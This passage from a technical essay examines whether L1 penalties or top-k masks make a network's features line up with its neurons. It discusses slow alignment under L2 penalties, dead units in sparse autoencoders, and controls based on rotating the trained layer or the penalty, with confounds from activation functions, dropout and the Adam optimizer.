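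The commenter also asked why the model needs L1, since features with opposite signs can share a neuron without it. The researcher replied that without L1, every neuron would have nonzero weights for every feature, and the encoding would be rotationally symmetric. The features would only have to be at least 90 degrees apart, and it wouldn't make sense to ask what a particular neuron represents. L1 makes that question meaningful by creating a privileged basis.

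*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests, but doesn't test, separating two features by duplicating the neuron they share, halving the outgoing weights, adding noise to the incoming ones and training a little longer. If the noise is independent for the two features and nothing else pushes them apart, each should keep the copy that the noise favored. They would then end up on different neurons only about half the time.

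The published paper adds that noise in the neurons can also cause features to share a neuron. A later survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes the mechanism as established in simplified settings and says that Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models. It adds that when a neuron responds to several features, we can't tell from that alone whether the cause was a lack of neurons or the random initialization.

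### Unequal L2 penalties also turn the layer slowly

Alignment can be slow even without an L1 penalty or false minima. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, 2020) gave each hidden neuron of a linear autoencoder a different L2 penalty on its encoder and decoder weights. Like the unequal activity penalty h₁² + 2h₂², this selects the principal directions and assigns them to the neurons in order, if the variances along those directions are distinct and the penalties are small enough. Every local minimum is global, so training can't get stuck at one with the wrong basis.

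Training still took a long time to find the right rotation. Bao and colleagues describe the loss around the solutions as a narrow, ring-shaped valley. Its walls are steep because rescaling a component raises the reconstruction error. Rotating the layer moves it along the valley floor, which slopes only slightly. Gradient descent needs small steps to stay stable between the walls, and these steps make little progress along the floor.

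The condition number measures this difficulty. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature at the minimum, and plain gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to it. Bao and colleagues derive a lower bound that holds even for the best choice of penalties. If the principal directions of a d-neuron layer have variances d, d − 1, …, 1, the bound works out to

(d − 1)³(d − 2)/d.

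This is 13.5 for 4 neurons, about 6,200 for 20 and about 950,000 for 100, so alignment can become impractical in wide layers even though the network reconstructs its inputs well. Gradient descent slows down when the symmetry is weakly broken. *Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking* (2018) explains that an exact symmetry doesn't cause this problem, because moving along directions with exactly zero curvature would not reduce the loss.

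Bao and colleagues' remedy, the rotation augmented gradient, adds a small rotation to each training step. It rotates each pair of neurons by an angle proportional to the average product of their activations, so the rotation stops when the neurons are uncorrelated. The decoder compensates for the encoder's rotation, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged to first order. Near the solution, the speed of alignment depends on the gaps between the variances rather than on a penalty weight.

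This method aligned a layer of 20 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits, faster than unequal penalties did when both used gradient descent with momentum. Bao and colleagues then used artificial data with 1,000 input dimensions and counted the epochs until the distance to alignment fell to 0.3. This distance is one minus the average squared cosine between each principal direction and the closest decoder column. The Adam optimizer sped up alignment with unequal penalties, but the widest layers still did not reach 0.3 within 50,000 epochs.

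The remedy finds principal directions, so it would not help with our two sparse features, which have equal variances and are uncorrelated in every rotated basis. For a linear layer with an L1 penalty, the equivalent shortcut is to rotate the network after fitting it, as Liu and colleagues do. This avoids waiting for a small λ to rotate the layer during training.

### How a top-k mask trains

A top-k mask has no penalty weight to slow the rotation. In an autoencoder with shared weights, the part of a misaligned feature that the mask discards adds to the task loss, so gradient descent can correct the misalignment about as fast as other reconstruction errors.

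Under top-k selection, only the selected neurons receive a gradient, so an early lead tends to grow. Suppose k = 1 and two neurons respond to the same input of length 1, with shared weights of 0.6 and 0.5 along it. The mask keeps the first neuron, and a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its weight to 0.75, while the second neuron's weight stays at 0.5. If the second neuron isn't selected for any other input either, its weights never change. With an L1 penalty, both neurons would have learned from the input before one of them became dominant.

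A large λ can silence neurons in an L1 layer when their activations add more to the penalty than they take off the rest of the loss. Under a top-k mask, a potentially useful neuron can die just because its initial activations were too small to rank among the k largest. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders with identical settings had almost no dead units on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

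They trace most of this difference to the average of the data. Let x be an input, μ the average input and w a unit's encoder weights. Before any bias, the activation is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first part is the same for every input. If μ is large compared with the variation around it, the units whose weights point toward μ are selected every time. Simon and colleagues use γ, the ratio of the length of μ to the length of the vector of standard deviations, to predict how many units are dead at the start. For 8,192 units, k = 64 and 100,000 inputs, their formula gives about 94% dead units when γ = 5, including about 20% whose activation is never positive.

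Some of these units recover during training. A unit with a positive activation can enter the top k when competing activations shrink. A unit that is always negative can recover only after the autoencoder's bias has learned to subtract the average. With a large γ, this was so slow that 75% to 90% of units were still dead after 2 million steps.

Subtracting the average from the data beforehand removes one cause of dead units. This alone reduced the share of units that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero on the protein model ESM3. In a few layers, units also died because most of the variance lay in a few directions. Rescaling the data to equal variance in every direction prevented this, but it also removes differences in variance that could help select a basis.

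Another common remedy gives dead units their own training signal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* adds an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that trains them to reconstruct the error the active units leave. It typically counts a unit as dead after 10 million tokens without activation, uses the 512 dead units with the largest activations, and gives this loss a weight of 1/32. This adds about 10% to the computation. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK helps units that stay inactive because others have larger activations, but not those whose pre-activations are always negative, so it can't replace centering when γ is large.

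Smaller values of k leave more units dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies top-k autoencoders to medical text retrieval, reports an average of 374 dead units out of 9,216 at k = 256, and 2,713 at k = 64. An auxiliary loss of the same kind reduced the average at k = 64 to 38, though the count varied widely across three runs. The autoencoders in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) also used such a loss, but those with smaller k took much longer to revive their dead units, and some never revived all of them.

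Even units that occasionally fire can remain poorly trained. In tests on artificial data with about 15 active units per input, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that many units counted as dead still fired, though very rarely even with the auxiliary loss. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had reached poor local minima.

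## Testing a trained layer and ruling out other causes

If the features of a trained layer line up with its neurons, an L1 penalty or a top-k mask may be the cause. But activation functions, dropout and the Adam optimizer can also act on one coordinate at a time, so any of them could have aligned the features with the neurons. We can separate these causes by rotating the trained layer, searching for a better basis, retraining without the penalty or mask, and retraining with the penalty or mask applied in a different basis.

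### Rotating the trained layer

We can test a trained layer by multiplying its hidden activations by a random rotation Q, before any top-k mask, and multiplying the next weight matrix by Qᵀ to undo the rotation. We then measure the changes in the output and in the average L1 norm separately, because a top-k mask is part of the function the network computes, whereas an L1 penalty is only part of the training loss.

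In a linear layer with an L1 penalty, rotating the activations and then applying the inverse rotation leaves the output unchanged, but the rotation changes the penalty. If ten of 768 neurons are active with equal strength, a random rotation multiplies the penalty by about 7. In a top-k layer, the rotation must come before the mask and the inverse after it. For the same ten active neurons, a mask with k = 10 discards nothing in the original basis but keeps only about 10% of the squared length after a random rotation, so the output changes.

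The result depends on where we insert the rotation. A rotation after the last operation that acts on single coordinates never changes the output, because the next weights undo it exactly. If we rotate before a ReLU, the output changes even if the layer has no mask. To test the mask alone, we leave the ReLU where it is, rotate its output, apply the mask by absolute value and rotate back.

A higher penalty after rotation shows that the activations are sparser along the neurons than along random directions, but it doesn't show why. If the penalty barely changes, the activations may be dense, or they may be sparse in some other basis.

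In their 2023 study of the residual stream (the vector that a transformer's layers read from and write to), Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis, which doesn't require a penalty. For an activation vector with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power of the coordinates divided by the square of their average square. It is about 3 for a random direction in a wide layer. If k of d neurons are active with equal strength and mixed signs, it is about d/k, or 77 in our example. In a language model with 200 million parameters, they found that the kurtosis was far above 3 in the neuron basis and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

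A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis. *Spark Transformer* (2025) describes a language model that keeps about 8% of its feedforward activations, using a threshold that assumes a Gaussian distribution. The activations remained roughly Gaussian after training, so their kurtosis before thresholding should be near 3, even though the threshold acts on individual neurons. After thresholding, it would be high because most activations are zero. We couldn't tell from either number whether features line up with neurons.

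### Searching for the cheapest rotation

We can also search for the rotation Q that minimizes the average L1 norm of Qh and check whether it is a signed permutation. A simple search takes two neurons at a time, rotates them to the best angle in their plane, and repeats until no pair improves. It should start from several random rotations as well as the current basis, because features with values 0 and ±1 can have a second minimum 45 degrees away. If the angles between decoder columns could change during training, the search should let them change too.

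If the L1 penalty selected the layer's current basis, the search should find no rotation with a lower L1 norm. An activation function that aligned the same sparse features with that basis would produce the same result, so this result alone doesn't identify the cause. If the search does find a better rotation, training may have stopped too early or settled in a local minimum, or another influence may have outweighed the penalty.

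With too few inputs, the search finds a sparse basis even in pure noise. For example, 100 random vectors of length 1 in a layer of 768 neurons are almost at right angles to one another, so one rotation can bring each of them close to a different axis. This rotation lowers their average L1 norm from about 22 to about 2.4, but leaves the average for new random vectors at about 22. We therefore have to run the search on many inputs and test the result on others.

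For a top-k layer, we search for the rotation that gives the lowest task loss with the top-k mask applied, retraining the next layer's weights for each rotation we try. If k exceeds the number of active features, many rotations may give the same lowest loss.

If training continues from the better rotation and the layer drifts back toward its old basis, the optimizer may be responsible. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, warns that a rotation can leave a network's function unchanged and still alter its later training, because many optimizers depend on the basis.

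### Retraining without the penalty or mask

One control is to retrain the network with λ = 0 for an L1 penalty, or k = d for a top-k mask, using the same initial weights and data order. If the alignment disappears, the penalty or mask was necessary in that setup. If the alignment remains, something else is sufficient to produce it, though the penalty or mask might also have been sufficient on its own.

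A second run should replace the L1 penalty with a squared L2 penalty that has the same coefficient for every neuron, weighted to give about the same task loss as the L1 run. This separates the effect of penalizing individual coordinates from the effect of keeping the whole vector short. If the coefficients were unequal, the L2 penalty would itself select principal directions, and the comparison would no longer be neutral.

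Setting λ to zero doesn't necessarily make the activations dense. Cetin and colleagues, for example, apply their L1 penalty after a ReLU, which already sets negative activations to zero. Comparing such a layer with and without the penalty measures what the penalty adds to any axis preference the ReLU may already create.

### Moving the penalty or mask to another basis

The most direct test rotates the penalty or mask but not the neurons. It uses a random rotation R, chosen before training and kept fixed. The L1 penalty becomes λ‖Rh‖₁ instead of λ‖h‖₁. For a mask T, RᵀT(Rh) replaces T(h), which rotates the activations, applies the mask and rotates back.

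Suppose R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The penalty and the mask now treat these two activation vectors as follows:

| h | Rh | Penalty | Result of a top-1 mask in basis R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (3, 4) | 7λ | (3.2, 2.4) |
| (3, −4) | (5, 0) | 5λ | (3, −4) |

The vector on a single neuron now has a higher L1 penalty than the vector along a row of R, and the top-k mask changes it but leaves the row vector unchanged. If the penalty or mask aligns the features, the features should now follow the rows of R and spread across many neurons.

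To measure this, we find the largest squared cosine between each feature's direction and any axis of a given basis. This score is 1 for a feature that lies along an axis. For a random direction, it averages about 0.015 with 768 neurons but 0.82 with two, so the test separates aligned features from random ones much more clearly in a wide layer. We compute the score in the neuron basis, in R, and in a third, random basis as a baseline.

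| Features follow | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| R's axes | The penalty or mask determines the basis | Sometimes the result is guaranteed by algebra |
| The neurons | Something tied to the neurons is stronger | A ReLU can make R's axes unreachable |
| Both, in part | Two influences compete | Training may have stopped partway |
| Neither | Nothing has selected a basis | λ may be too small, or the data too symmetric |

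The algebraic guarantee applies to a linear layer trained by plain gradient descent. If we rotate the hidden layer, h′ = Rh, and rotate the encoder and decoder to match, the objective doesn't change. If the initial weights also come from a distribution with no preferred direction, runs in h and runs in h′ differ only by the rotation. For such a layer, the experiment only tests whether the code is correct. We can learn more from it when the layer or the optimizer also contains something tied to individual neurons.

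A ReLU creates the opposite problem. Its outputs can't be negative, but in a wide layer nearly every row of a random R has entries of both signs. So the features can't lie along R's axes, even if the L1 penalty would have aligned them in a linear layer. Applying the ReLU in basis R as well removes this obstacle, but then we can't separate the ReLU's effect from the penalty's. We need to run the test with the ReLU in each basis, or without a ReLU.

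### Activation functions

An elementwise activation function can align activations without any sparsity penalty. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small image autoencoders in which tanh acted along the axes of a chosen basis instead of on individual neurons. Training used no regularization and relied on gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't favor any axes. In the main experiments, the measured layer had no activation function before it, so tanh couldn't have produced this alignment simply by limiting the range of its outputs.

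Bird's method sweeps a cone through the plane of two basis vectors and counts how many activation vectors fall inside it. The cone usually extends about 26 degrees to each side of its axis. After training, the count rose and fell with the directions of the tanh basis. The neurons' own basis gave only a small peak, and a random basis gave no signal. This experiment is close to the rotated control we want for L1, but it tests tanh instead of the penalty.

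Bird also tried bases whose vectors were not at right angles. With n + 1 evenly spread vectors in n dimensions, activations lay away from these vectors in the smaller networks and along them in larger ones. With many more vectors than dimensions, activations aligned with the special directions in some networks and lay away from them in others, so breaking the symmetry doesn't guarantee alignment. The evidence comes mainly from plots of small autoencoders, which show that the mechanism exists better than they show how strong it is in large models.

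A rotation-symmetric activation function provides a control. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that changes only the vector's length:

f(h) = tanh(‖h‖) · h/‖h‖.

Ordinary tanh turns (3, 4) into about (0.995, 0.999), which is close to the 45-degree line. The symmetric version gives about (0.6, 0.8), preserving the original direction. The two functions are identical along a single axis. Activations tended to gather in discrete clusters with ordinary tanh and to stay continuous with the symmetric version. If we put the L1 penalty on a layer with the symmetric function, any remaining preference for the neuron axes must come from something other than the activation function, such as the penalty or the optimizer.

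### The Adam optimizer

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Its first step therefore moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by nearly the same amount. A gradient of (5, 0) gives a step along (1, 0). If we rotate the gradient to (3, 4), the step points along (1, 1) instead of (3, 4), so Adam's steps don't rotate with the network.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies models whose output depends only on a product of two matrices, as in our linear layer. Adam's updates keep the same form under signed permutations of the hidden coordinates, but not under general rotations. Signed permutations are also the only rotations that preserve the L1 norm, so we can't separate Adam's influence from the penalty's by checking which rotations matter.

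Elhage and colleagues came to suspect the Adam optimizer by ruling out other explanations for the residual stream's unusually large coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. These large values remained when the network used a rotation-symmetric normalization step. Rotating the finished network barely changed its loss, which also made rounding errors an unlikely cause.

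They then trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one each time. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original, and in both, the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with a shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared when they rotated the vectors into the basis in which the layers compute. In the model with independent rotations, only small tails appeared in that basis. The layers apparently establish the special axes together, which they can do only if they share a basis.

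This was strong evidence against rounding errors, but it pointed to Adam only by elimination. A later forum replication compared optimizers directly on a 12-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value of 3. With momentum gradient descent, it stayed near 3, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. For that model, the evidence that Adam caused the high kurtosis is convincing. But the experiment doesn't show that single neurons represent single features, because a few coordinates that are large on every input would also raise the kurtosis.

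We can rule out Adam's dependence on the axes as a cause by training with a different optimizer. Singh shows that gradient descent with or without momentum, Muon, Shampoo, and a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights preserve the hidden layer's full rotational symmetry. RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor depend on the axes, as Adam does.

In Singh's experiment on attention layers, two copies of a transformer start out computing the same function but differ by a hidden rotation. Under Adam, the copies separated at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights were 56% apart. Under gradient descent, they stayed about as close as copies that differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. We could repeat this on a linear layer with gradient descent, first with λ = 0 and then with an L1 penalty. If the copies separate only with the penalty, the penalty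 caused the separation. We would still have to test whether it aligned the features.

If a network trains well only with Adam, we can keep Adam and rotate its axes. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) derives a procedure that rotates the gradients, computes Adam's step for each coordinate, and rotates the step back. This is equivalent to running ordinary Adam on rotated weights. We can then apply the penalty in basis R and Adam in a different random basis S, while an activation function still acts on individual neurons. The basis the features align with shows which of the three had the strongest influence, though a weaker one might still have aligned the features by itself.

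### Dropout

Dropout sets each hidden activation to zero at random during training, with a probability called the dropout rate. An experiment posted on a forum added dropout to the toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, which has a linear hidden layer and a ReLU only at the output. Each feature was active with probability 0.2. In models with two hidden neurons, the experiment used the direction of the longest feature vector as the layer's orientation.

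Without dropout, the orientations were spread evenly around the circle. At low dropout rates they avoided the neuron axes, and at rates above about 50% they aligned with the axes. The effect was much weaker or absent when the features were dense.

We can explain the avoidance with a single feature whose vector w has length 1. If the encoder and decoder share w, dropout adds noise to the output in proportion to w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. This is 1 on an axis and 0.5 at 45 degrees, so spreading the feature over both neurons halves the noise. The calculation doesn't explain why the preference reverses at high dropout rates. Switching dropout off in the control runs removes the problem, and applying dropout in a third rotated basis would test whether it is a cause.

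### Specialized neurons without an activation function

Robinson and Bonner (2025) looked for special axes in image networks, including in layers whose outputs don't pass through an activation function, in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* They used a layer's neurons to predict one person's brain responses to images, ranked the neurons by their weight in the prediction, and refitted the prediction with only the top-ranked ones. If a few neurons predict much better than a few randomly rotated coordinates, the useful information is concentrated along the neuron axes.

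This happened in several networks. In some transformers, the neurons did as well as the principal directions, a stricter baseline than random rotations. Training the same architecture on image-text pairs or without labels gave more specialization than training it to classify images.

A layer can therefore have special axes even without an activation function at its output. But these networks contain activation functions elsewhere, and the training methods can differ in more than the optimizer. Robinson and Bonner suggest weight-by-weight optimization as an explanation but don't test it. A test of an L1 or top-k layer should compare the neurons with principal directions as well as random ones, and repeat the comparison with λ = 0 or without the mask.

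### Language models trained with sparse activations

Several recent language models apply L1 or top-k to their hidden activations during training. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give the clearest comparison in *Sparse Transformer*. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer and keeps eight of them after a ReLU. To score a neuron, they have a second language model describe what activates it, then use the description to predict whether the neuron is active on new examples.

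Neurons in the masked model scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 in an equally wide model without the mask and 0.5 for guessing. All the models shared a random seed and data order, so this is a careful comparison, and it shows that the mask makes the neurons easier to describe. But both models also used a ReLU, an Adam-family optimizer, and a procedure that reinitialized neurons that were almost never active. The comparison doesn't show whether the mask would have singled out the neurons without these. Training with the mask in a rotated basis would show whether the high scores move with the mask.

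The model also allows a rare test against known directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained a top-k sparse autoencoder on one layer's output, with the same width and the same k as the layer itself, so the autoencoder could have represented the true output directions exactly. It reconstructed the output with a normalized error of only 0.038, but the average cosine between a true direction and its closest match was 0.465. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a mask has selected the right basis.

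Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, mask the hidden states themselves, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates in all but the last two layers. They measure the entropy of each neuron's activity over the vocabulary, which is low when the neuron responds to few tokens. In 24-layer models, the entropy was about 6 to 7 in the masked layers, compared with roughly 8 to 9.5 in most layers of an ordinary model. It rose again in the TopK models' two unmasked layers. This fits a direct effect of the mask, but a neuron that is usually zero can respond to only a limited set of tokens, so part of the drop may reflect sparsity. Training also used an Adam-family optimizer.

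*FactorEngram* (2026) puts an L1 penalty on the coefficients of a memory module and trains the module together with the language model. Context then modulates these coefficients. If it modulates each coefficient individually, the basis would remain privileged even without the penalty (λ = 0), so a rotated control would have to rotate the penalty and the modulation separately.

We found no rotated control for any of these models, for *Spark Transformer*, or for the L1-trained models of Cetin and colleagues. Such a control could share one R across layers or use an independent R in each, and Elhage and colleagues' results suggest trying both. With a shared R, the layers can still establish special axes together. Independent rotations make this much harder, so they come closer to testing each layer's penalty or mask on its own.
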